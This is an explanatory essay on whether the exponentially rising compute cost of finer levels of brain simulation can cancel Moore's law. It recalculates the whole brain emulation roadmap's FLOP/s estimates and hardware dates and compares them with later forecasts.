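# Whether the exponential cost of more detailed brain simulation can cancel Moore's law

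## The argument and the terms it uses

Brain simulation is the modelling of nervous systems on a computer. Neuroscientists use it to study circuits such as the one in the lamprey's spinal cord that drives its swimming. Some researchers have also proposed it as a route to machine intelligence, arguing that a program that reproduced everything relevant in a human brain should think about as well as the brain does. Such a program would need an enormous amount of computing, but computers have improved exponentially for decades, and forecasters have tried to predict the year when hardware will be powerful enough. Sceptics reply that each finer level of biological detail multiplies the computing required, so that requirement grows exponentially too. If intelligence depends on fine detail, they argue, better hardware may never make up the difference.

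### Why simulate a brain

Whole brain emulation is attractive because it would require little understanding of intelligence. In their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that a builder mainly needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change state. The builder does not need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. If coherent oscillations matter for thought and arise from the properties of neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce them even if its builders did not know about them. Builders still need enough understanding to recognise which data are relevant and check that the model behaves properly.

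In the roadmap, a simulation reproduces some properties of a system, while an emulation reproduces all those that matter to how the system behaves. For example, an emulator of an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the operations on them, but not the voltages in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom also define the two terms more strictly. A system with input I has a state x(t), which evolves by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and an output g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it produces the same output, within a tolerance, when given the same input and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if its state also evolves by the rule f, up to a relabelling of the states.

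The physical Church–Turing thesis holds that a computer can compute whatever a physical process can. If true, it makes brain emulation possible in principle but, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, not necessarily feasible. Feasibility depends on the level of detail, meaning the smallest kind of part that the model represents. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap has eleven levels. Level 1 represents whole mental functions, level 2 brain regions, level 3 the average activity of groups of neurons, and level 4 individual neurons that fire. Level 5 adds the ion channels and voltages along each neuron's membrane, level 6 the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters, and level 7 proteins and gene expression. Levels 8 and 9 add the states and positions of protein complexes, level 10 single molecules, and level 11 quantum states. A "deeper" level is a finer one, with a higher number.

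Simulations further down this list require less insight from the builder but more computing. Physicists understand the basic mechanics of molecules well, whereas nobody can fully say what a brain region computes, but a brain has vastly more molecules than regions. In that sense, brain simulation uses computing to make up for what neuroscience has not yet explained, and the sceptic's argument is about how much computing that takes.

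### Forecasts from brain-equivalent computing

Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP without the "/s" means a total number of operations. Older forecasts use "ops" (operations per second) or MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Conversions between these units are inexact, but only by small factors. For example, the forecasting group AI Impacts lists an estimate as 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s that its originator gave as 10^14 instructions per second. This factor of three hardly matters because estimates for the brain differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

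The originator was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had been making such estimates since the 1970s. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' machines could then do. He wrote this up in 1974, and people thought it horribly pessimistic. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he concluded that electronics could close the million-fold gap in ten years.

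Twenty years later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power by comparing functions instead of counting switches. The retina is neural tissue whose function robot vision programs can imitate. It performs about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec then plotted the MIPS that $1,000 had bought in each year since 1900, extended the curve, and predicted that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s.

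In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second as the lower end of a range and calculated the upper end from the brain's anatomy. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17, which he gives as 10^17. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, so the lower figure was about six doublings away and the upper about sixteen. Assuming doubling times of 12 and 18 months, Bostrom predicted that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper between 2015 and 2024. According to Dettmers (2015), the inventor Ray Kurzweil also forecast human-level AI by comparing an estimate of the brain's computing power with the exponential growth of hardware.

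The growth in these forecasts is called Moore's law, though strictly the term refers to something narrower. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Neither statement is about speed or money. Bostrom noted that the term was used loosely and proposed keeping it for a different claim, that computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar grows exponentially. This quantity is price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys. Forecasts need it because a project that cannot get faster chips can still buy more of them. They also depend on the sum chosen. Bostrom had in mind the machine that $100 million would buy, and Moravec one for $1,000. Grace (2015) objects that Moravec set his threshold far too low, because a $1,000 "brain" working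 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that.

Modest errors change forecasts of this type only slightly. Bostrom calculated that if he had underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of ten, the date would slip by three to five years. But his estimate assumed a fairly crude model of the neuron. In a 2005 postscript he discussed the Blue Brain project, a Swiss collaboration with IBM that was modelling neurons with their individual shapes and ion channels. He estimated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, two orders of magnitude above his own upper figure. IBM's Blue Gene/L had already passed his lower figure by then, but he saw no accompanying dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he added that he thought the probability of superintelligence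 by 2033 was below 50%.

### The four premises

The move from 10^17 to 10^19 is the sceptic's starting point, since nothing guarantees that the descent stops there. Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Each deeper level of detail multiplies the computing that a brain simulation needs.
2. The computing that people can afford grows only exponentially, by a fixed factor in each period.
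3. Intelligence by this route needs a deep level, so a model that stops at a shallow one will not think.
4. No shortcut avoids the cost, because no cheaper model behaves as the deep one does.

The sceptic concludes from these premises that hardware progress will never provide the computing power needed to simulate a thinking brain, or will do so only very late. This contradicts one of the assumptions Sandberg and Bostrom list for brain emulation, that a computer people could build can simulate the lowest level of detail the emulation includes.

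A blog post by Dmytry (2013) puts numbers on the argument. Dmytry supposes that a faithful simulation has to divide the brain into a grid of cells 50 nanometres across, update each cell 10,000 times a second, and use 100 operations for each update. The total is about 10^25 FLOP/s, a billion times the speed of the best supercomputer of the day. To pack a billion times as many transistors into the same area, manufacturers would have to shrink each one by a factor of about 31,000 in length and in width. Chip features then measured 22 nanometres, and the spacing of the silicon lattice is about 0.5 nanometres, so the process then in use could not shrink transistors that far, and Dmytry thought its possible successors highly speculative. The result depends heavily on the third premise. Dmytry says only that the 50-nanometre grid "may well be" necessary, and if a coarser grid were enough, the total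 would fall by many orders of magnitude.

Many brain scientists find the forecasters' models too simple. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman argues that the forecasters vastly underestimate the brain's complexity, partly because each brain is unique and keeps changing with experience. This complexity makes a brain harder to copy, but it does not establish how detailed the copy must be. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) called hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because the necessary level of detail was still unknown, and it repeated the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s.

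The early forecasts relied on shortcuts. Moravec's figure leaves each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he conceded is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was counting on efficient programs that imitate groups of a thousand neurons at once. Bostrom expected that anyone who knew enough to simulate the neurons one by one would also learn to replace such groups with something that needs less computation. But he recognised that if researchers can find the replacement only by studying a complete working simulation, it will come too late to bring the first machine forward. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise thought that the first emulations might have to run at a more detailed level than later ones, because researchers would not yet know what they could safely leave out. A sceptic can therefore accept that shortcuts are possible and argue only that they will come too late for the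 first emulation.

### What "exponential" can mean

Computer scientists classify a method by how its cost grows with the size n of the problem. The cost is polynomial if it stays within a fixed power of n, such as n squared or n cubed, times a constant. It is exponential if each unit added to n multiplies it by a fixed factor, as with 2^n. (The standard textbook, Garey and Johnson (1979), in *Computers and Intractability*, extends "exponential" to every cost that is not polynomial.) Garey and Johnson worked out running times for a machine that takes a microsecond per step, and also how much larger a problem the same hour of computing could handle on a machine 1,000 times faster:

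| Steps needed | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 60 | Largest n after a 1,000-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^2 | 0.0001 seconds | 0.0009 seconds | 0.0036 seconds | 31.6 times as large |
| n^3 | 0.001 seconds | 0.027 seconds | 0.216 seconds | 10 times as large |
| 2^n | 0.001 seconds | 17.9 minutes | 366 centuries | larger by about 10 |

These costs are worst cases, and a method with an exponential worst case sometimes runs quickly on problems that arise in practice. Still, the last column shows why the word "exponential" matters so much in an argument about hardware. Its implications for brain simulation depend on what n counts, which can be at least three different things in discussions of the subject.

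The required computation may be exponential in the number of levels of detail, as it would be if each step down the roadmap's list multiplied it by roughly the same factor. But the list is finite, and once the necessary level is settled, the required computation is a fixed amount that steady exponential growth in computing will eventually exceed. On this reading, the need for more detail only delays the simulation, possibly for a long time, unless hardware stops improving first. The required computation also isn't exponential in the resolution of the model. Halving the spacing of Dmytry's grid multiplies the number of cells by eight, so the number of cells grows as the cube of the resolution, which is polynomial growth, and is exponential only in the number of halvings.

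If n is instead the number of parts in the simulation, such as neurons, and the computation required grows as 2^n, each doubling of computing power would add only one neuron to the largest brain that anyone could simulate. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, so no plausible rate of hardware progress would be enough. The early forecasters assumed far slower growth. In Bostrom's formula, computation is proportional to the number of neurons, so twice as many neurons, each with the same number of synapses, require twice as much. Evidence that deep levels require a lot of computation does not undermine this assumption, because a model can require a lot per neuron and still require only twice as much when the number of neurons doubles.

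The third candidate for n is the length of the prediction, or the number of digits to which it has to be right. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. An initial error ε becomes roughly ε·e^(λt) after time t, where λ is a constant of the system, so forecasting further ahead within a given tolerance requires exponentially greater precision about the starting state. Even systems with few parts can be this hard to predict. Newton solved the motion of two gravitating bodies, but the three-body problem has resisted a general solution. Chou (2023) recounts in *The Computational Lens* that the computer scientist Andrew Yao has proposed to explain this difficulty by limits on computation. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a network of three neurons can already be chaotic, and they think it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics, in which case no model will track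 a particular brain indefinitely. But they add that the brain works despite being full of noise, and they suggest that a model is good enough if its errors are smaller than that noise, since its behaviour is then practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. That standard seems sufficient for building an intelligent machine, though not for predicting what a particular person will do next year.

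The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on what "exponential" means. The best-supported of the three claims is that the computing power required rises steeply with each more detailed level of simulation, which implies that hardware will catch up very late. To show that it will never catch up, a sceptic has to show either that the computing power required grows exponentially with the number of neurons or that available computing power stops growing before it reaches the level required. Someone who concludes that hardware can never catch up because molecular detail requires so much computing power is using evidence for one sense of "exponential" to support a conclusion that depends on another.

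## How much computing each level of detail needs

The sceptic's first premise is that each deeper level of detail multiplies the computing a brain simulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom put numbers on this in their roadmap. For most of their eleven levels, they estimated how many parts a program would have to track, how many operations it would spend on each part at each step of simulated time, and how many steps it would take for each second of brain activity. Multiplying these gives the speed at which a computer would have to work to run the simulation in real time:

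FLOP/s = parts × operations per part per step × steps per second

### The roadmap's estimates

The table below lists the roadmap's figures for a human brain. The last column, added here, shows each level's total divided by the previous level's.

| Level | Parts | Operations per part per step | Steps per second | Total, FLOP/s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | 100 to 1,000? | ? | ? | ? | |
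| 2. Brain region connectivity | 10^5 regions, 10^7 connections | ? | ? | ? | |
| 3. Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 10^3 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^4 |
| 6. Metabolites | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^3 |
| 7. Proteins | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10 |
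| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^21 states and locations | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^3 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 10^13 |
| 11. Quantum states | about 10^26 atoms, or fewer molecules | ? | 10^13 to 10^20 | ? | |

Level 11 has no total because Sandberg and Bostrom give its requirements in quantum bits, and the computing needed to track quantum states exactly on an ordinary computer could grow exponentially with the number of particles. They describe all these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable".

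At level 5, the program treats each neuron as a branching electrical cable and cuts it into short compartments, each with a single voltage. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10^4 compartments per neuron, about one for each synapse, so 10^11 neurons need 10^15 compartments. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so the simulation needs 10^4 steps per second. At 10^3 operations per compartment per step, the total is 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 FLOP/s.

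However, the roadmap gives the middle factor as 10^3 operations "per ms per compartment". A second has 10^3 milliseconds, so that reading gives 10^21 FLOP/s. This lower figure agrees with a count by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce. He found that the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the standard description of how ion channels produce a nerve impulse, takes 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, or 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^15 compartments. The estimate could also be too low. The roadmap gives each compartment ten state variables, and a program that spent 10^3 operations on each variable at every step would need 10^23 FLOP/s. The level 5 estimate is therefore uncertain by about a factor of ten in each direction, even if every biological assumption behind it is right.

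An appendix to the roadmap contains bigger errors. It puts the computing needed for the same Hodgkin–Huxley brain simulation at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, apparently because nobody converted milliseconds to seconds. It also puts the memory needed at 1.12 × 10^28 bits, although 10^15 compartments with 14 bytes each need only 1.12 × 10^17 bits. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* repeats the larger memory figure as the top of its range for storage.

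The factors in the level 4 row multiply to 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 = 10^19, but the printed total is 10^18. The printed total would be correct for 10^14 connections, the number *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used in its simulation of a whole human brain. A 2005 simulation by Izhikevich provides a rough independent check. It ran 10^11 simple spiking neurons with 10^15 synapses on 27 processors at 3 GHz, and each second of brain time took 4.2 million seconds, or about seven weeks. That is 3.4 × 10^17 processor cycles per simulated second. If a processor does one or two useful operations per cycle, each simulated second takes somewhat fewer than 10^18 operations, so 10^18 looks closer than 10^19.

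At level 10, the program follows single molecules. A litre of water holds about 3 × 10^25 molecules, so the roadmap's count of 10^25 is reasonable, though most of those molecules are water. The 10^15 steps per second correspond to a step of one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. With 10^3 operations per molecule per step, the simulation needs 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^15 = 10^43 FLOP/s. A computer performing 10^18 operations per second would need about 3 × 10^17 years to simulate one second. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, existing molecular simulations typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds and reach a few microseconds on the best hardware, whereas an ion channel often takes milliseconds or longer to open or close. The report calls it unrealistic at present to simulate even one neuron in this way for long enough to be useful.

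### How steeply the cost rises

Each level with a total needs more computing than the one before it, so the first premise holds for these estimates. But the increase from one level to the next ranges from a factor of 10 to a factor of 10^13. If level 4 is corrected to 10^19, the increase from level 3 to level 4 becomes 10^4 instead of 10^3, and the increase from level 4 to level 5 becomes 10^3 instead of 10^4. The other increases stay the same.

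No single exponential fits these numbers. From level 3 to level 9, the computing required rises by 15 orders of magnitude in six steps, an average factor of about 300 per step. Extending that trend by one level gives between 10^32 and 10^33 FLOP/s for level 10, more than ten orders of magnitude below the roadmap's figure. A trend fitted to all the levels up to 10 has a factor of 10^4 per step, which is far larger than the increases at levels 7 and 8.

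The irregularity comes from how Sandberg and Bostrom defined the levels, which they adapted from a hierarchy that the neuroscientist John Fiala had proposed at their workshop. The levels classify models by what they contain. Moving from level 6 to level 7 means adding about ten times as many chemical species to the same compartments with the same time step. Moving from level 9 to level 10 replaces the model's parts with 10,000 times as many and shortens the time step by a factor of a billion. If the roadmap had put metabolites, proteins and protein complexes in one level, the same estimates would show a single increase of 10^5 instead of three smaller ones. The roadmap also has a second list of simulation scales, with seven entries instead of eleven. A claim that the computing required is "exponential in the level" therefore depends partly on how the levels are divided.

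More of the increase in computing comes from time steps than from the number of parts. Between levels 3 and 10, the number of parts grows by 12 orders of magnitude, the operations per part by 3 and the steps per second by 13. Operations per part stay at 10^3 from level 5 onwards, whether the part is a stretch of membrane, a concentration or a molecule, which suggests that Sandberg and Bostrom used a round figure where they had no better one. Memory has to hold the parts but not the steps, so it grows much more slowly than computing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 8,000 terabytes for level 4 and 10,000 for level 5, an increase of a quarter, while the computing rises ten-thousandfold.

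The computing needed also varies widely within a level of detail. In Izhikevich's comparison, the simplest spiking model, integrate-and-fire, takes 5 operations per millisecond and can reproduce 3 of the features he looked for in real neurons. A model he designed himself takes 13 operations and reproduces 21 features. The Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 1,200 and reproduces 19. It needs more operations because it describes the actual ion channels, whereas Izhikevich's model imitates only the pattern of firing. All three models represent the neuron as a single point. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that adding its branches would increase the computing needed by another three or four orders of magnitude.

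The computing needed to emulate an old games console shows a similar rise with accuracy, in a small system whose parts engineers understand. An article excerpted in Slashdot's *A Quest For the Perfect SNES Emulator* put the processor speed needed to play games for the Super Nintendo, a console of the early 1990s, at 25 MHz for a rough emulator and up to 3 GHz for an accurate one. That factor of 120 understates the difference because a modern processor does more in each cycle. However, the lower figure may be too low. Ars Technica's *"Super ZSNES" is a stab at a modern SNES emulator* (2026) reports that the rough emulator ZSNES ran some games at full speed on a 233 MHz chip, which would reduce the factor to 13. Much of the additional work goes into keeping the console's processors in step. In ZSNES the main processor ran more than 40 per cent too fast during the opening of one Zelda game,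 so the spinning triangles came to rest too early.

Emulating a machine's circuitry takes far more computing. A participant in the MetaFilter discussion *The world of perfect video game emulation* (The Devil Tesla, 2011) cited DICE, an emulator described as working at the level of transistors. On a 3 GHz processor, it ran Pong, one of the simplest video games ever sold, at 5 to 10 frames per second, compared with about 60 on a television. A Super Nintendo emulator can be accurate without simulating transistors. The developer of bsnes, the accurate emulator in the comparison, claimed full compatibility on the grounds that people had tested every commercially released game and he had fixed every fault they found. He did not claim that his program was identical to the hardware, and he thought nobody could verify such a claim.

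### Making a grid finer

Several things change at once between the roadmap's levels, so it is easier to see how much more computing added detail needs when a program solves the same equations at a higher resolution.

Suppose a program divides the brain into cubic cells r metres wide. A brain has a volume of about 1.4 litres, or 1.4 × 10^-3 cubic metres, so the number of cells is 1.4 × 10^-3 / r^3. Sandberg and Bostrom give this formula for models that have to represent the space between neurons as well as the neurons themselves. (For a width of 10 micrometres, the formula gives 1.4 × 10^12 cells, not the 1.4 × 10^18 they state, which is the number for cells 0.1 micrometres wide.) Making each cell k times narrower multiplies the number of cells by k^3.

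Narrower cells also require shorter time steps. Suppose the program updates every cell at each step from the current values of its immediate neighbours, so that an influence can move only one cell per step. A real influence travelling at speed v crosses a cell of width r in r/v seconds. If the steps are longer than that, the simulated influence lags behind the real one, and the errors usually grow until the results are useless. Cells k times narrower therefore need k times as many steps. For diffusion, the random spreading of molecules, they need k^2 times as many, because molecules take about r^2/D seconds to spread across a cell, where D measures how fast they diffuse. Some methods avoid such short steps by solving for all the cells together, but then each step takes more computation.

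If the number of operations per cell stays the same, the total cost grows by:

- k^3 × k = k^4 when influences travel at a fixed speed
- k^3 × k^2 = k^5 when they spread by diffusion

Doubling the resolution therefore multiplies the computing needed by 16 or 32, and a tenfold increase in resolution multiplies it by 10,000 or 100,000. Like the number of cells, the computing needed is polynomial in the resolution and exponential only in the number of doublings. After m doublings, it has grown by a factor of 16^m or 32^m. The number of doublings is limited. About 14 reduce the cell width from 10 micrometres to 0.5 nanometres, the scale of small molecules.

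The formula also gives Dmytry's figure of about 10^25 FLOP/s for a 50-nanometre grid, which has 1.1 × 10^19 cells, each updated 10^4 times per second at 100 operations per update. Cells 0.5 nanometres wide would be a hundred times narrower, so the computing requirement would rise by a factor of 100^4 or 100^5, to 10^33 or 10^35 FLOP/s. The grid would then have about 10^25 cells, as many as the molecules in the roadmap's level 10, yet level 10 needs 10^43 FLOP/s. Almost all of the difference comes from the time step. The finer grid needs 10^6 or 10^8 steps per second, while a simulation of single molecules needs 10^15 because it has to follow their vibrations. The fourth-power and fifth-power rules hold only as long as the equations stay the same. Replacing concentrations with individual molecules adds new physics with its own time scale, which can sharply increase the computing requirement.

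The rules can also overstate how much computing a neuron model needs. A compartment model divides a neuron only along its length, so making the compartments k times shorter multiplies their number by k rather than k^3. Voltage spreads along a passive cable much as a substance diffuses, so a program that updates each compartment from its neighbours may need k^2 times as many steps, which would bring the total computing to k^3 times as much. Halving the length of the compartments would then take 8 times as much computing, compared with 32 times for a grid in which substances diffuse.

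### Estimates since the roadmap

The roadmap also lists some simulations that researchers had run by 2008, which can be compared with its estimates. In a 2006 simulation on an IBM Blue Gene, 22 million neurons with six compartments each took 5,942 seconds for every second of brain time on a machine rated at 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That comes to about 5 × 10^8 operations per compartment for each simulated second. An earlier simulation of part of the cerebellum, with about 316,000 compartments, took 4,500 seconds at 76.8 × 10^9 FLOP/s, or about 10^9 operations per compartment. The level 5 estimate allows 10^7 operations per compartment for each simulated second. Both machines' figures appear to be peak speeds, so the simulations probably performed much less arithmetic than this, but the owner still has to pay for a machine with that peak speed.

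Large brain simulations still leave most of a supercomputer's arithmetic capacity unused. Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion spiking neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, and sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is about 1 per cent of the combined peak of the 18,432 nodes they used, which is about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The program mostly passes very short messages between processors and fetches scattered items from memory, and the arithmetic units have to wait while it does so. The sustained speed also doesn't show how much computing a real-time simulation needs, because the same simulation can run on less computing power if it takes longer over each second of brain activity. Simulations with more detailed neurons have so far covered smaller brains. Feng and colleagues cite one of a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which used 145,728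 nodes to simulate 9 million neurons in more biophysical detail.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* makes new estimates for two kinds of model. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons, which it estimates need 4 to 40 operations each per millisecond. For 10^11 neurons, that is 4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, not counting synapses. The more complex one gives each neuron five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and has synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. At Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 operations per compartment per millisecond, its neurons alone need 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

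Synapses often need more computing than neurons. Updating 10^15 synapses every 0.1 milliseconds takes 10^19 operations per second, even if each update is a single operation. The report nevertheless concludes that a machine like Colossus, xAI's cluster, could simulate a human brain at the more complex level. Colossus can in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The roadmap's estimate for level 5, 10^22 FLOP/s, is a hundred times higher, mainly because it is based on 10^4 compartments per neuron instead of five.

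This may seem to conflict with *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which warns that more brain-like neurons or synapses would easily push a human-scale simulation beyond today's exascale computers, which perform about 10^18 operations per second. But scientific supercomputers are rated using 64-bit numbers, and clusters built for AI can reach higher speeds partly by using shorter, less precise numbers. Whether a brain simulation can tolerate that loss of precision depends on the model.

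A program can save much of the work on synapses by updating them only when a signal arrives. At the 100 signals per second that Bostrom assumed in 1998, a program that updates every synapse 10,000 times per second makes 100 updates for each signal. According to the 2025 report, such "event-driven" methods should reduce the total computation by a factor of about 100 or more. They work less well for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, whose state changes continuously, and in densely connected networks with high firing rates, where managing the events can use up much of the saving. The estimates could also rise again, because neither of the report's two models includes the long-term changes in synapses that would let an emulation form new memories, and a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

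The estimates are lowest when the aim is to match what a brain can do without copying how it works. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and judged it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He reached this range by estimating the computing needed to model neurons' signalling and learning only in as much detail as performance requires. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and gave a chance of under 10% that more than 10^21 would be needed. Level 5 and the more detailed levels in the roadmap's table need about 10^21 FLOP/s or more.

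An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal dynamics and Carlsmith's machine does not, so his range does not show that the roadmap's deeper levels use more computing than an emulation needs. His range is also not a minimum, because a program unlike the brain might do the same tasks with less. Carlsmith noted that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary, and that his choice of experts may have favoured low figures. His estimates assume ample memory and communication, which Feng and colleagues' simulation lacked, and that someone has already found the right software.

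## What happens when exponential cost meets exponential growth

The estimates for a human brain span thirty orders of magnitude, from Carlsmith's 10^13 FLOP/s to the roadmap's 10^43 for modeling it down to single molecules. If computing grows exponentially, the wait for a simulation depends on the logarithm of the computing it needs, and the logarithm of even an enormous number is small.

### The waiting time

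Suppose the computing that a fixed budget buys grows tenfold every T years. After t years the budget buys 10^(t/T) times as much as it does today. A task that needs R times today's computing becomes affordable when 10^(t/T) equals R, which happens after

t = T × log10(R) years

Here log10(R) is the number of tenfold increases it takes to reach R. If T is 5 years, a task that needs a thousand times today's computing becomes affordable in 15 years, and one that needs a million times today's computing becomes affordable in 30.

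Suppose each level of detail costs a times as much as the one before, and today's budget is just enough for one level. A simulation d levels deeper costs a^d times as much, so the wait is T × log10(a^d), or d × T × log10(a). Each extra level therefore adds the same wait, T × log10(a) years. Between levels 3 and 9, the roadmap's figures rise by a factor of about 300 per level on average, which adds about 12 years per level if T = 5.

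The sceptic is right, then, that the rising computing requirements offset part of Moore's law. When each further level of detail multiplies the computing required by a fixed factor, exponential growth in computing produces only linear growth in detail. This cancels Moore's law if "cancel" means making progress steady instead of exponential, but not if it means stopping progress. Since there are only a few levels, steady progress eventually reaches the last one.

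Even the change from exponential to linear depends partly on how progress is measured. Halving the cell width in a three-dimensional grid multiplies the computing required by 16 or 32, so at T = 5 each halving takes 6 or 7.5 years. The number of halvings therefore grows linearly with time, while the cell width in nanometres shrinks exponentially.

The computing requirement would have to keep rising to cancel hardware growth year by year. Something similar happened when Bostrom's estimate rose from 10^17 operations per second in 1998 to 2 × 10^19 in 2005, a factor of 200 in seven years. Computing with T = 5 grows only 25-fold in that time. But his estimate rose because he considered a deeper level, and nobody can keep adding deeper levels indefinitely.

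The formula gives the date when a budget buys a certain speed. A related calculation finds the best time to start a job of fixed size, since a faster machine bought later may overtake one bought now. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked this out for computing that doubles every 18 months, or grows tenfold in about five years. If a job takes N months on today's machine, someone who waits s months and then buys a new one will finish after

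s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

Machines get faster by about one part in 26 each month, so waiting another month shortens a job by more than a month only if the job would still take longer than 26 months. The best plan for a longer job is to wait until it would take 26 months, and then start. If the job would take N months on today's machines, the wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a job of 41.2 months, the wait is a year, and the job finishes about three months earlier than if it had started at once.

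Under the same rule, the wait for molecular simulation is surprisingly short. Simulating one second of brain activity at level 10 would take about 3 × 10^17 years on a machine that performs 10^18 operations per second. If the doubling continued throughout, the fastest plan would be to wait about 86 years and then compute for a little over two, finishing in about 88 years.

### The roadmap's dates

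Sandberg and Bostrom used this kind of calculation to estimate a date for each level of detail. They extended a curve of computing per dollar and found when it reaches the amount each level needs. Sandberg (2014) credits this method to the philosopher Toby Ord in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. The dates are only for hardware, not for when anyone will be able to scan a brain or understand the scan.

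The value of T depends on which computers the forecaster looks at. From historical data, Sandberg and Bostrom derived three values:

- 3.7 years for the price-performance of supercomputers
- 3.9 years for the speed of supercomputers, whatever they cost
- 6.4 years for the price-performance of ordinary commodity computers

The last figure is converted from the growth in instructions per second per dollar, which had risen tenfold every 5.6 years. Floating-point speed had grown a little more slowly, roughly as the 0.88th power of instruction speed, so its tenfold growth took 5.6 / 0.88, or about 6.4, years.

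The table's dates for the levels assume a budget of $1 million and use the 3.7-year and 6.4-year figures. The commodity dates follow from their formula, but the supercomputer dates do not. The supercomputer formula starts from Roadrunner, which performed about 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million. Yet the table gives 2008 as the year when $1 million would buy the 10^15 FLOP/s that level 3 needs, and a footnote cites Roadrunner as the evidence. The supercomputer dates therefore fit a budget of about $100 million. For $1 million, each date should be 7.4 years later, because computing per dollar would have to grow tenfold twice.

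The following table shows the printed dates, together with dates recalculated from the roadmap's own formulas:

| Level | Commodity, $1 million (printed) | Commodity, $1 billion | Supercomputer (printed as $1 million) | Supercomputer, $1 million (corrected) | Supercomputer, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neurons | 2042 | 2023 | 2019 | 2026 | 2015 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 2068 | 2049 | 2033 | 2041 | 2030 |
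| 6. Metabolites | 2087 | 2068 | 2044 | 2052 | 2041 |
| 7. Proteins | 2093 | 2074 | 2048 | 2056 | 2044 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 2100 | 2081 | 2052 | 2059 | 2048 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 2119 | 2100 | 2063 | 2070 | 2059 |
| 10. Single molecules | 2201 | 2182 | 2111 | 2118 | 2107 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, a human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. After the correction, that conclusion still holds for supercomputers, but for commodity computers it holds only with a budget of around a billion dollars.

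They also remarked that exact costs hardly matter, because a tenfold increase adds only about five years. This follows from the formula, since multiplying R by ten adds 1 to its logarithm and therefore T years to the wait, and five years is roughly midway between the T values of 3.7 and 6.4. The roadmap's table lists 10^18 FLOP/s for level 4, but the factors in the table imply 10^19. If the higher figure is right, level 4 arrives only four to six years later.

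The remark is much less reassuring about the choice of level. Going from level 4 to level 10 multiplies the computing by 10^25, which adds 92 years at the supercomputer rate or 159 at the commodity rate. The last step, to level 10, accounts for more than half of that time, at 48 and 83 years respectively.

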